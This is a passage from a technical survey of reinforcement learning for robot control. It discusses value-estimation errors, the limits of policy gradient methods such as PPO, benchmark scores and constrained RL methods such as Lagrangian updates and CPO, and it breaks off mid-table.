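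Some later bounds depend on fewer policies. *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* (2016) uses a coefficient that depends only on the policy actually computed, which makes it easier to estimate, though it can still be infinite. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) restricts learning to a set of policies, which can be chosen to stay close to the data, and adds a term for the performance lost to this restriction. But a coefficient that covers only the policy's own behaviour leaves out the states that a shove can put a robot in.

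### When training diverges

These bounds assume that the error in each round stays below some ε, but in deep reinforcement learning it may grow without limit. This can happen when an algorithm combines function approximation with bootstrapping and off-policy data. Bootstrapping means computing targets from current estimates instead of from complete observed returns. Off-policy data usually consists of transitions that older versions of the policy collected and stored in a replay buffer. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the deadly triad.

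*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses an example from the 1990s to explain how value estimates can diverge. State A leads to state B and every reward is 0, so both values should be 0. The value function has a single weight w and estimates the value of A as w and of B as 2w. With γ = 0.99, the target for A is 1.98w, so an update at A moves both w and the next target further from zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update at A multiplies w by 1.098, and 100 such updates multiply it by more than 11,000. In the policy's own data, B appears many times for each visit to A, and the updates at B pull w back to zero. Separate table entries for A and B would also prevent the divergence, and so would targets based on observed returns. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, such failures occur because bootstrapping methods typically do not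 minimise any fixed objective.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often this happens with deep networks by training variants of Q-learning on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings for each game. No true value could exceed 100, but in 61 percent of the runs with standard Q-learning targets, at least one estimate did. Estimates frequently passed a million before falling back to plausible levels, but none grew without bound. Larger networks produced unrealistic values more often, although the team had expected them to behave more like lookup tables.

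The same problem occurs in continuous control as in Atari games, which have only a few discrete actions, when training makes heavy use of little data. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. They collected 1,000 random transitions on a simple simulated task in which a finger spins an object, then updated the networks up to 100,000 times without adding data. The value estimates diverged even for the state-action pairs in the training set. In a humanoid running task with 32 updates per new transition, the estimates diverged at arbitrary times during ordinary training. Rescaling the critic's internal features to unit length stopped the divergence in the finger task and allowed learning to continue.

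The learned values can be wrong for the current policy even when they don't diverge. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) used TD3, another standard actor-critic algorithm, to train a simulated dog to walk. They included the usual safeguards against divergence and set aside 5 percent of the transitions for validation. They then reset the simulator to the validation states, took the current policy's action in each, and checked the critic against the result. Its error was larger on these actions than on the recorded ones. Every update relies on the critic's estimates for such actions, although the buffer may contain no example of them. Replacing 5 percent of each training batch with transitions from a learned model of the dynamics made training much more stable.

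### Overestimation

The largest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 1. The largest estimate then averages about 1.5. Bellman targets contain a maximum of this kind, and bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states. If every target is too high by 1 and γ = 0.99, the estimates can become too high by 100.

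*ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower limit on this bias for Q-learning in a simple problem, a single choice among k actions with noisy rewards. After n episodes, the expected overestimate is at least of order σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a reward. Running a hundred times as many episodes reduces this limit only tenfold.

Actor-critic methods train an actor instead of calculating a maximum, but the effect is similar because each update moves the policy towards whatever the critic rates highly. Voelcker and colleagues compare this to an adversarial search for overestimated values. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved that even small gradient steps can cause overestimation. They also measured it in DDPG, then a leading algorithm for continuous control, on two simulated walking robots. The critic's average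 estimate was clearly above the average return of 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy.

To counter overestimation, Fujimoto and colleagues introduced TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in every target. SAC uses the same minimum. The result can be too low, as *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) points out. Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation a much smaller problem, because training moves the policy towards overrated actions and away from underrated ones. This argument is weaker for safety, because an emergency manoeuvre that the policy has rarely tried may have a low estimate, and if the policy avoids the manoeuvre, the estimate never gets corrected.

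Two critics also help only as far as their errors differ. They learn from the same data and usually from the same targets, so they can be wrong in the same direction. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *CARE-VI* that disagreement between critics cannot reveal an error that both share. Any method that treats agreement between critics as a sign of safety can therefore miss these errors.

Recent measurements show that large errors persist. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the value estimates of TD-MPC2 against the average return of 100 episodes. TD-MPC2 plans a few steps ahead with a learned model and uses model-free value estimates for everything beyond. The error was 15 percent for a one-legged hopper that had to stand up and 231 percent for a trotting dog. On two humanoid tasks with 61 action dimensions, it was 746 percent and 2,159 percent, the latter meaning that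 the estimate was about 23 times the true value. Lin and colleagues attribute the errors to a mismatch in the data. The planner chooses the actions during training, but the critic estimates the value of a separate policy network. The planner seldom makes that network's mistakes, so the training data seldom contain them.

Whether a critic's estimates are too high or too low can depend on the states used to test it. *Dream-MPC* (2026) evaluated TD-MPC2's critic on episodes from a different, more successful controller for a running dog, and found that the estimates were too low. A critic can overestimate the value of its own policy and still underestimate the value of states that only a better policy reaches.

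A more accurate critic does not always come with a better policy. *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (Roditis, Filntisis and Maragos, 2026) compares the critics of five algorithms with actual returns on four simulated walking tasks. The critic of the paper's own algorithm, a more conservative variant of SAC, almost never overestimated returns, but it had the largest average error of the five on three of the tasks. On one of those three, a four-legged "ant", the algorithm also learned the best policy of the seven algorithms trained, with an average return of about 7,170 against 6,090 for the runner-up. A critic can greatly underestimate returns and still support a good policy, because a constant error leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. On a two-legged walker, however, several other algorithms had both smaller errors and higher returns.

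A constant error in a critic's values need not harm performance, but it matters to anyone who uses the values themselves as evidence. If the critic estimates the chance of a collision, for example, the error makes that estimate wrong.

### Small Bellman errors, large value errors

Measuring value error takes many test runs, often from states that only a simulator can restore. The Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, is much easier to compute from recorded data, and training usually works by reducing some version of it. However, a small Bellman error does not necessarily mean that the values are accurate.

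*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) showed that a small Bellman error does not guarantee accurate value estimates. The Bellman error at one state-action pair equals the value error there minus the discount factor γ times the expected value error at the next pair, so similar errors mostly cancel. If every estimate is too high by 100 and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is only 1 everywhere. If the estimates are too high or too low by 1 at random, the average Bellman error is also about 1. With this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 over the policy's own states can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

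When the data omit some transitions, learned values can have zero Bellman error on the data and still be arbitrarily wrong. Suppose that state A leads to state B, all rewards are 0, the discount factor is 0.99, and the data contain the transition from A to B but none from B. Estimates of 99 for A and 100 for B satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on all the available data, although both true values are 0.

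Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by estimating the values of fixed, fully trained policies in simulation. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. The other was the fixed-policy counterpart of fitted value iteration, which holds the targets fixed while it fits a function to them. Each method learned either from the policy's own runs or from noisy runs with up to half the actions random. The results for a simulated humanoid are as follows, with value error as a fraction of the average true value.

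| Method | Data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation | Policy's own runs | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Direct minimisation | Noisy runs | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted targets | Policy's own runs | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Fitted targets | Noisy runs | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy data, directly minimising the Bellman error made it almost 7,000 times smaller than the other method's, but the value error was six times larger. The Bellman error from direct minimisation fell when the data got worse, because with transitions missing there were more ways to make the two sides of the Bellman equation agree. The simulator was deterministic, so random outcomes cannot explain the result.

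A bound on the Bellman error at every state and action also bounds the value error, since the largest value error is at most the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ. Sampling alone rarely gives such a bound. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) studies functions that are constant within groups of state-action pairs, and notes that data can reliably reveal the largest Bellman error only if every group receives a sufficient share of the samples. For a 42-dimensional humanoid, most groups would contain states that the humanoid has never visited.

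## Why policy gradient training can stop short of the best policy

Policy gradient methods directly adjust a policy's parameters in whichever direction seems to raise its return. They provably reach the best controller for the linear quadratic regulator, but no such theorem covers a walking robot. When training the robot, the learner has to estimate the gradient from noisy samples, and the return can change so sharply with the parameters that even an exact gradient would be little help.

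### The policy gradient and PPO

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, usually the weights of a network, and let π(a | s) be the probability density that the policy gives to action a in state s. The expected discounted return J(θ) then has the gradient

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the average is over runs of the current policy. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the amount by which action a beats the policy's average behaviour in state s. (For discounted returns, the exact formula also multiplies the term for step t by γᵗ, which most implementations leave out.)

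Suppose the cart's policy draws its braking from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 m/s² and standard deviation 0.1, and on one step it draws 0.6. The gradient of log π with respect to the mean is then (0.6 − 0.5)/0.1² = 10. If the harder braking has an advantage of 2, this sample contributes 20 to the gradient, which pushes the mean up, and if the advantage is −2, it contributes −20, which pushes the mean down. The formula needs no model of the cart. Using A instead of Q removes much of the noise from the gradient. It leaves the average gradient unchanged because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions.

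Proximal policy optimization (PPO) turns this formula into a loop:

1. Run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, often 2,048, and record what happens.
2. Estimate the advantage of each recorded action by combining the observed rewards with a value network's estimates for later states. Errors in the value network enter the policy update here.
3. Update the policy. For each recorded action, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let Â be its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â), where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range and ε is usually 0.2. Once a good action has become 20 percent more likely, making it likelier still earns nothing.
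4. Fit the value network to the new data by regression, then discard the data and start again.

Common implementations combine the third and fourth steps. Ten passes through a batch of 2,048 samples, in groups of 64, make 320 small updates.

PPO maximises a surrogate for the true return that is accurate only near the old policy. It simplifies an earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the old policy and the new one. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) restates the guarantee behind this limit. The true return is at least the surrogate's estimate minus 4βγ/(1 − γ)² times the largest KL divergence at any state, where β is the largest advantage. For γ = 0.99 and β = 1, the multiplier is 39,600.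 An update with a divergence of 0.04, a typical limit in practice, could therefore lower the return by 1,584 without violating the guarantee. Under the same assumptions, no update can change the return by more than 100, so at typical step sizes the guarantee rules out no possible loss.

PPO's clipping does not strictly limit the size of an update either. Once ρ has passed 1.2 for a good action, the gradient for that action is zero, so clipping does not bring ρ back down. In Wang, Zhang and Gao's tests on a simulated one-legged hopper, standard PPO regularly exceeded the clipping limit. A version that made only one pass through the data stayed within the limit but learned a worse policy.

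### When small differences outgrow the discount

All of this assumes that J has a useful gradient. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, showed that it may not. Start two runs of the same deterministic policy from slightly different states. If the closed loop is unstable or chaotic, the gap between the runs grows roughly as e^(λt) after t steps, where λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. Discounting meanwhile shrinks the weight of step t to γᵗ. When λ is below −log γ, discounting wins, and a small change in the starting state changes the value by at most a proportional amount. When λ is above −log γ, the theorem guarantees only that

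|V(s′) − V(s)| ≤ C · |s′ − s|^α, with α = −log γ / λ.

Mathematicians call this property Hölder continuity. J(θ) also has it, with the same exponent, as a function of the policy's parameters. When α is below 1, a function can be infinitely steep at a point, as the square root is at zero, and it can be jagged at every scale, like a fractal. For γ = 0.99, −log γ is about 0.01, so a gap that grows by slightly more than 1 percent per step is enough to bring α below 1.

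The exponent α comes from counting the steps it takes two runs to separate. If the state space has size 1, a gap of δ between them grows to that size in T = log(1/δ)/λ steps. Before step T the two runs incur similar costs, and afterwards their costs can differ completely. The costs after step T have a total weight of γᵀ/(1 − γ), and γᵀ equals δ^α.

Wang, Herbert and Gao give a one-dimensional example. The state s lies between −1 and 1, each step costs |s|, and the next state is the action, clipped to the same range. Under the policy a = 2s with γ = 0.99, a run that starts at s = 0 stays there, and its total cost is 0. From s = 10⁻⁶, the state doubles at every step and reaches 1 at step 20, after which every step costs 1. The discounted cost is about 82.7 out of a possible 100. The exponent α is only 0.0145, so starting closer to zero barely lowers the cost. To halve the cost, the run would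 have to start about 6 × 10²⁰ times closer to zero.

Adding a small offset to the policy has the same effect as slightly changing the starting state. From s = 0, the policy a = 2s + 10⁻⁶ also has a cost of about 82.7, and an offset of 0.01 gives a cost of about 94. A learner that reduced its offset from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ would therefore lower its cost by only 11 or 12 points, and would have to bring the offset even closer to zero to remove the remaining 83.

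However, λ describes the closed loop, so it depends on the policy. With a gain of one half instead of 2, the same offset of 10⁻⁶ causes a loss of about 0.0002, because the policy shrinks deviations instead of doubling them. The problem therefore arises mainly with policies that leave the system unstable, as most do early in training.

The theorem is also limited to infinite runs. Over a finite horizon, the objective is smooth whenever the dynamics, costs and policy are, though it can still be hard to optimize. In the example, the cost of the first 20 steps alone rises by about 875,000 per unit of distance from zero. The theorem gives only a minimum degree of regularity. The example proves that no better minimum holds for every system, but a particular system can be much smoother. For instance, if every state has the same cost, J is constant however chaotic the dynamics are.

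Wang, Herbert and Gao tested how rough J is in practice by evaluating it at many parameter settings near randomly initialised network policies for three simulated machines. For a pendulum, J was close to a straight line at small scales. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, J became more jagged as γ rose from 0.8 to 0.99, and the estimated exponent was 0.43 at γ = 0.9. The hopper showed the same trend with γ. These tests summed 1,000 steps, so they show roughness at the scales tested but cannot show that a gradient fails to exist. Lowering γ made J smoother for the acrobot and hopper, but γ = 0.8 gives an effective horizon of only about five steps, too short for a controller that has to start braking 20 steps before a wall.

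### How noise in the policy helps and harms

Policy gradient methods usually train a policy that adds random noise to its actions. The noise smooths the objective, because the learner optimizes the average of Q over nearby actions. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that for Gaussian noise the smoothed function obeys the heat equation, with the variance of the noise in the role of time. Heat flow smooths any initial temperature pattern, so the smoothed objective has a gradient even when the original has none.

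Blurring the cost also changes the objective. In the one-dimensional example with a gain of 2, averaging the cost over starting points with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives about 97 at the centre, where the true cost is 0, so the best point looks hardly better than its neighbours. Reducing the noise during training restores the original objective, but this amounts to running the heat equation backwards, which is unstable because tiny errors in the blurred function can correspond to very different original functions.

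For a single state, the 2024 paper proves that the blurred objective has no strict local maximum with any amount of noise, so training can always either improve the policy or move across a flat region. This helps explain why policy gradients work as well as they do. But a network uses the same weights for all states, so a change that improves the policy at one state can worsen it at another. These effects can cancel, leaving a total gradient of zero at a poor policy.

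In one of the paper's experiments, a hopper learned to stand when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.5, but training failed at 0.005 and at 5. After 100 rounds with a suitable noise level, the objective was smooth around the learned policy, although it had been jagged around the initial one. Another experiment used a planar quadrotor, a drone with two propellers that moves in a vertical plane and must give both propellers exactly equal thrust to hover. Wang, Herbert and Gao started training at the optimal controller, which they had computed by classical methods. Performance collapsed after one round and never recovered, because the optimum was a spike in the objective that the noise had smoothed out. The experiment shows that policy gradient training can leave the best policy even when it starts there. It does not show that such training fails for all drones, since Mestres and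 colleagues trained one with PPO-style estimates.

### What PPO's estimates looked like in 2018

The formula for the policy gradient is exact, but training relies on inexact estimates. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured the accuracy of these estimates for PPO and TRPO on simulated hoppers, walkers and humanoids. For the humanoid, it approximated the true gradient with ten million recorded steps and compared it with estimates from about 2,000 steps, the usual amount per update. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was low, fell as training went on, and was sometimes zero or negative. The policies still kept improving, perhaps because many updates weakly correlated with the true gradient add up to progress.

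The value networks fitted their own training targets well, but their predictions on held-out data from the walker differed from the actual returns by about 50 percent. They were still useful as baselines, since policies trained without one earned almost ten times less reward.

Ilyas and colleagues also compared the surrogate with the true return along the direction of each update. Early in training the two rose together, but later, steps that increased the surrogate often lowered the true return. Using far more data per update largely fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO.

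One of their findings seems to conflict with the fractal result. When they averaged over enough runs, the humanoid's true return varied fairly smoothly with the parameters. But they evaluated noisy policies, whereas Wang, Herbert and Gao switched the noise off before measuring J, so smoothing by the noise may explain the difference. Robots usually run the noise-free version of a learned policy, whose return can be much less smooth than the quantity that training improves.

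### Better value estimates

In 2025, Wang, Zhang and Gao found that much of PPO's advantage over the plain policy gradient comes from updating its value network more often. The plain algorithm updates the policy and the value network once each per batch of data. PPO updates both hundreds of times, and clipping keeps the policy from moving too far while the value network catches up. Wang, Zhang and Gao gave the plain algorithm extra value updates and changed nothing else. With 50 or more value updates per batch, it matched PPO on the hopper, walker and half-cheetah (a two-legged runner) and beat it on a four-legged ant and a humanoid, with five training runs per task.

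Their explanation draws on the earlier theory. If J scales with the size of a change in the policy's parameters raised to a power α below 1, even a small policy step can change the true values a great deal, while the value network's output changes only in proportion to its own step. The value network therefore needs many steps for each policy step.

The comparison depends partly on PPO's settings. PPO did much better on the ant and the humanoid when Wang, Zhang and Gao used larger groups of samples and two passes instead of ten. Their measure of value error is also lenient, because they compared predictions with returns only from starting states. The difference oscillated around zero with enough updates, but that is weak evidence that predictions are accurate halfway through a run, such as after a stumble.

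### How well current methods perform

The 2018 measurements were taken on small networks, using algorithms that newer ones have surpassed. Most of today's leading model-free methods are actor-critic algorithms that reuse old data. They also improve the policy by gradient steps, but they compute the gradient through a learned critic.

The usual hard test is a set of dog and humanoid tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, where no policy can score more than 1,000 per episode. *WIMLE* (2026) lists scores after a million steps of experience, as fractions of this maximum. SAC, from 2018, reached 0.069. Three recent model-free methods, MR.Q, SimbaV2 and BRO, reached 0.796, 0.808 and 0.864. Of the model-based methods, TD-MPC2 reached 0.527 and the paper's own method reached 0.897. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents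 a method that matched or beat SimbaV2, MR.Q and TD-MPC2 across 73 tasks with a single set of hyperparameters. This method learns to predict features of the next state, but uses the predictions only to train its networks, not to plan.

*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scaled up SAC with 1,024 parallel simulations and networks of 2.5 million parameters, several times the usual size. It limited the size of the network's weights, features and gradients to stop critic errors from growing through bootstrapping. Over more than 60 tasks in ten simulators, the method generally beat PPO, with the widest margins on dexterous hands and humanoids. It trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints to walk on flat ground in about 20 minutes of simulation, while PPO needed about three hours. After four hours of training, the real robot climbed 15-centimetre stairs without cameras, though it had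 not trained on steps of that size. PPO needed nearly 20 hours to learn the same skill. The two methods used different reward weights, so tuning may explain some of the gap.

These results are strong evidence that rough objectives and poor gradient estimates do not prevent useful learning, and they contradict any theory that predicts general failure on humanoids.

### What a high score leaves open

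A high score does not show that a policy is close to the best one, because nobody knows the best possible score on these tasks. In one of their simulators, Kim and colleagues define a normalised score of 1 as roughly what their own algorithm reaches after very long training. On HumanoidBench, another set of humanoid tasks, they and *WarpSAC* (2026) use success thresholds, so 700 points for walking counts as full marks. The Control Suite's maximum score of 1,000 is a true upper limit, but it may be unreachable because a robot that starts from rest cannot be running at full speed on the first step. In *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), a comparison of planning and model-free methods, the best score for a running humanoid after a million steps is about 369, so the optimum lies somewhere between that and 1,000.

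Benchmarks can, however, show that a policy is far from the best, because one better policy is enough to prove it. The table compares Wang, Zhang and Gao's results with Kim and colleagues' reference scores, which come from five million steps of TD7, a 2023 actor-critic algorithm. The plain policy gradient (with extra value updates) and PPO ran for five million steps on the first two tasks and ten million on the third.

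| Task | Plain policy gradient | PPO | TD7 reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,602 | 1,965 | 4,075 |
| Walker | 3,458 | 2,528 | 7,397 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,929 | 4,489 | 18,165 |

On the half-cheetah task, PPO's return stopped at about a quarter of what another algorithm reached with half the data. Someone who compared only PPO and the improved plain policy gradient might have thought both were nearly optimal.

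Rare failures are even harder to detect from average return. Suppose a humanoid usually scores 900, but in one episode out of a thousand it falls halfway through and scores 450. Its average is 899.55. If it fell once in every hundred episodes, its average would be 895.5. That is 4.5 below 900, a smaller difference than the standard deviation of about 6 that *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* reports for its best results.

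Common ways of summarising results also hide failures. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolation*, studied how to combine improvements to SAC on 18 tasks, with eight training runs each. They scored each run by its highest return or success rate at any point in training, then took the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, because a few lucky or unlucky runs cannot decide the outcome, but it discards the worst results, which a safety case depends on.

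The return also depends on how heavily the designer penalises failure. For the G1, Kim and colleagues gave PPO a penalty with a weight of −200 for ending an episode early, as a fall does. Their own method had no such penalty, so ending early lost it only the rewards it would have earned afterwards. A slow, careful walk could earn a lower return than a fast one that occasionally ends in a fall, and training would then favour the fast one even if it found the exact optimum.

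## Constrained reinforcement learning and limits on expected cost

A designer who penalises failure in the reward has to choose the penalty's weight without knowing what behaviour it will produce. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost to leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set the acceptable amount of failure directly, and the algorithm chooses the weight.

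### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. For a cost function C, the expected discounted cost of a policy π is

J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ],

and the problem is to maximise the expected return J(π) over all policies with J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the limit.

If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, a limit of 0.01 on expected cost per episode permits an average of one crash per hundred episodes, or more with discounting. The expected cost is also an average over starting states. If one episode in 200 starts on ice, a policy that crashes every time it starts there can still meet the limit.

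The best policy may need to choose at random between behaviours. Suppose a robot has a fast gait with a return of 100 and a cost of 2, and a careful gait with a return of 60 and no cost. If the limit on expected cost is 1, the robot does best by tossing a coin before each run to choose its gait, which gives an average return of 80 at an average cost of 1. It then exceeds the limit in half of its runs. An MDP without constraints never requires such randomness. With one constraint and finitely many states and actions, choosing at random between at most two deterministic policies is always enough. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) notes this for costs averaged over time.

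### The Lagrangian method

The most common approach puts a price λ on each unit of cost and adjusts the price during training. It looks for the policy that maximises, and the price λ ≥ 0 that minimises,

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

A policy that exceeds the limit cannot be a solution, because a high enough price makes this expression as low as one likes. In 2019, Paternain and colleagues proved that choosing the price before the policy gives the same optimal value as choosing the policy first, so an algorithm can search for the right price and solve an ordinary MDP at each one. A typical implementation repeats three steps:

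1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost.
2. Improve the policy with PPO or a similar algorithm, using r − λC as the reward.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.

Suppose the limit is 25, the policy's cost is 45 and η is 0.01. The Lagrange multiplier then rises by 0.2 per round. If it starts at 0 and the policy only becomes careful when it reaches 2, the policy exceeds the limit for ten rounds. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost drops below 25. By then it may be too high, which makes the policy overcautious until the multiplier falls and the violations return. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe this delay as a well-known cause of oscillation. An earlier remedy, the PID Lagrangian method, also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing. CSPO temporarily increases the multiplier whenever the policy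 is over the limit. The increase is larger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy's parameters, and smaller where it responds strongly and a large correction would overshoot.

The strongest theorems about this method do not cover the network an engineer would normally deploy. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) proves its guarantee for a policy drawn at random from all the rounds of training. The average over rounds satisfies the limit even if the policy from the last round does not. For neural networks, Belouadah and colleagues prove only that an idealised version of CSPO approaches a policy that small changes cannot improve, which may still be a poor policy.

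### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced, aims to satisfy the limit after every update instead of only at the end. It extends TRPO with an estimate of how each update will change the cost. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the advantage from the policy gradient formula with cost in place of reward. From the current policy π_k, CPO looks for the new policy with the highest average reward advantage that satisfies

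J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and whose average KL divergence from π_k is at most δ. The states in these averages come from the old policy's runs and the actions from the new policy.

To compute the update, CPO treats the reward and cost as linear functions of the policy's parameters and the divergence as a quadratic one. It solves this simpler problem, then shortens the step until estimates from the recorded data satisfy the limits on both cost and divergence. If no permitted step would meet the cost limit, it takes the step that reduces cost fastest and ignores the reward.

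The estimate of the new cost is inexact because the new policy visits different states. Achiam and colleagues proved that

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here ε_C is the largest change in expected cost, at any state, from taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the old one. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the second term is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. These are realistic settings, and Belouadah and colleagues used the same γ and δ when they tested CPO. If ε_C stayed at 0.1, reducing the excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. (The true requirement is milder, because ε_C also shrinks with the step.)

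Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably keeps the expected cost within the limit if the starting policy is within it and all the averages are exact. The steps of this update could be too small for practical use, so they replaced it with CPO. In their tests on five combinations of robot and task, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, whereas a Lagrangian method exceeded the limit on the four-legged robot once the robot had learned to run. To leave some room for error, they also constrained an inflated cost that included a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

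CPO ignores the reward while its cost is over the limit, which can leave it stuck with a poor policy. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a small example with a cost limit of zero, in which the only route to the reward passes through a state with one unsafe action and one harmless action. The best policy enters the state and takes the harmless action. CPO can always lower the cost by entering the state less often, so it never learns to use the route more than it did at the start. SB-TRPO requires each update to aim for only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, 75 percent in the main experiments, which leaves some room to increase the reward.

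### Chance constraints, tail risk and zero cost

Frequent small violations and rare large ones can have the same expected cost. For example, suppose policy A takes one unsafe step in every run, and policy B takes 100 unsafe steps in one run out of a hundred and none in the others. Both average one unsafe step per run.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per run | 1 | 1 |
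| Probability of any unsafe step | 100% | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs | 1 | 20 |

A chance constraint limits the probability in the second row, so it favours B. A constraint on tail risk limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average in the third row, so it favours A. The right constraint for a machine depends on whether a single violation counts as a failure or the damage from violations adds up. Chow and colleagues showed in the 2010s that Lagrangian methods can handle both constraints, but both depend on rare events. If a policy crashes in one run out of a thousand, about 90 percent of batches of 100 runs contain no crash, and those batches give the learner no direct information about how to avoid one.

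Saute RL aims to keep the cost within the limit with probability one. It adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so that the policy's actions can depend on it, and penalises the policy once the budget runs out. If the penalty is finite, a large enough reward can still outweigh it, so violating the limit can give a higher return.

If no unsafe step is acceptable, the limit on expected cost can be zero. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero means that unsafe steps have probability zero, and Wagner and colleagues use this to turn a requirement on every run into a standard constrained MDP. However, in a Lagrangian method, the measured cost can never be below a limit of zero, so the Lagrange multiplier can never decrease. An early overestimate of the multiplier is therefore permanent, which tends to make the policy too cautious.

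### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Theorists distinguish two goals for a learner that has only estimates. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may fall short of the best return by ε and exceed the cost limit by ε. Under strict feasibility, it may still fall short on return but may not exceed the limit. Both goals allow a small probability that the method fails because of misleading samples. Both also limit only expected cost, so even a strictly feasible policy may crash as often as the limit permits.

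To achieve strict feasibility, an algorithm trains with a tighter limit than the real limit, d. Let f bound both the error in each policy's estimated cost and the shortfall of the policies that the solver returns, relative to the size of the rewards. Liu, Yang and Vaswani show that these errors can raise the final cost at most 4f above the training limit, so training with the limit d − 4f keeps the final cost at or below d.

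This works only if some policy can meet the tighter limit with room to spare. The Slater constant ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the original limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the safest policy has a cost of 10, so ζ is 15. If f is 2, the algorithm trains with a limit of 17, but if f is 4, the limit becomes 9, which no policy can meet. The theorem requires f to be at most ζ/6, or 2.5 in this example. A better analysis might allow a margin smaller than 4f, but once the error exceeds ζ, no policy can meet a limit tightened by even the error alone.

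These theorems do not apply to a limit of zero, which is the limit people most want for crashes. No policy can have a negative cost, so the margin ζ is at most zero.

When ζ is small, meeting the tighter limit can also sacrifice more return. One way to lower the cost by Δ is to use the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of runs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each of those runs may reduce the return by up to 1/(1 − γ). This is why the theorem's bound on the lost return, 16f/(ζ(1 − γ)), has ζ in the denominator. With f = 2, ζ = 15 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 213, although no policy can earn more than 100. The theorem then still guarantees the cost limit, but it guarantees nothing about performance. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, f would have to be below about 0.01.

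Reducing an estimation error tenfold usually takes a hundred times more data, so the number of samples needed for strict feasibility grows in proportion to 1/ζ². Recent results for problems with finitely many states and actions have this form. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, studied a learner that can only run episodes from the start. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, allowed m separate cost limits and gave the learner a generative model, as did Liu, Yang and Vaswani, who also treated linear problems, in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities are weighted sums of p known features. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length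 of an episode.

| Problem | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
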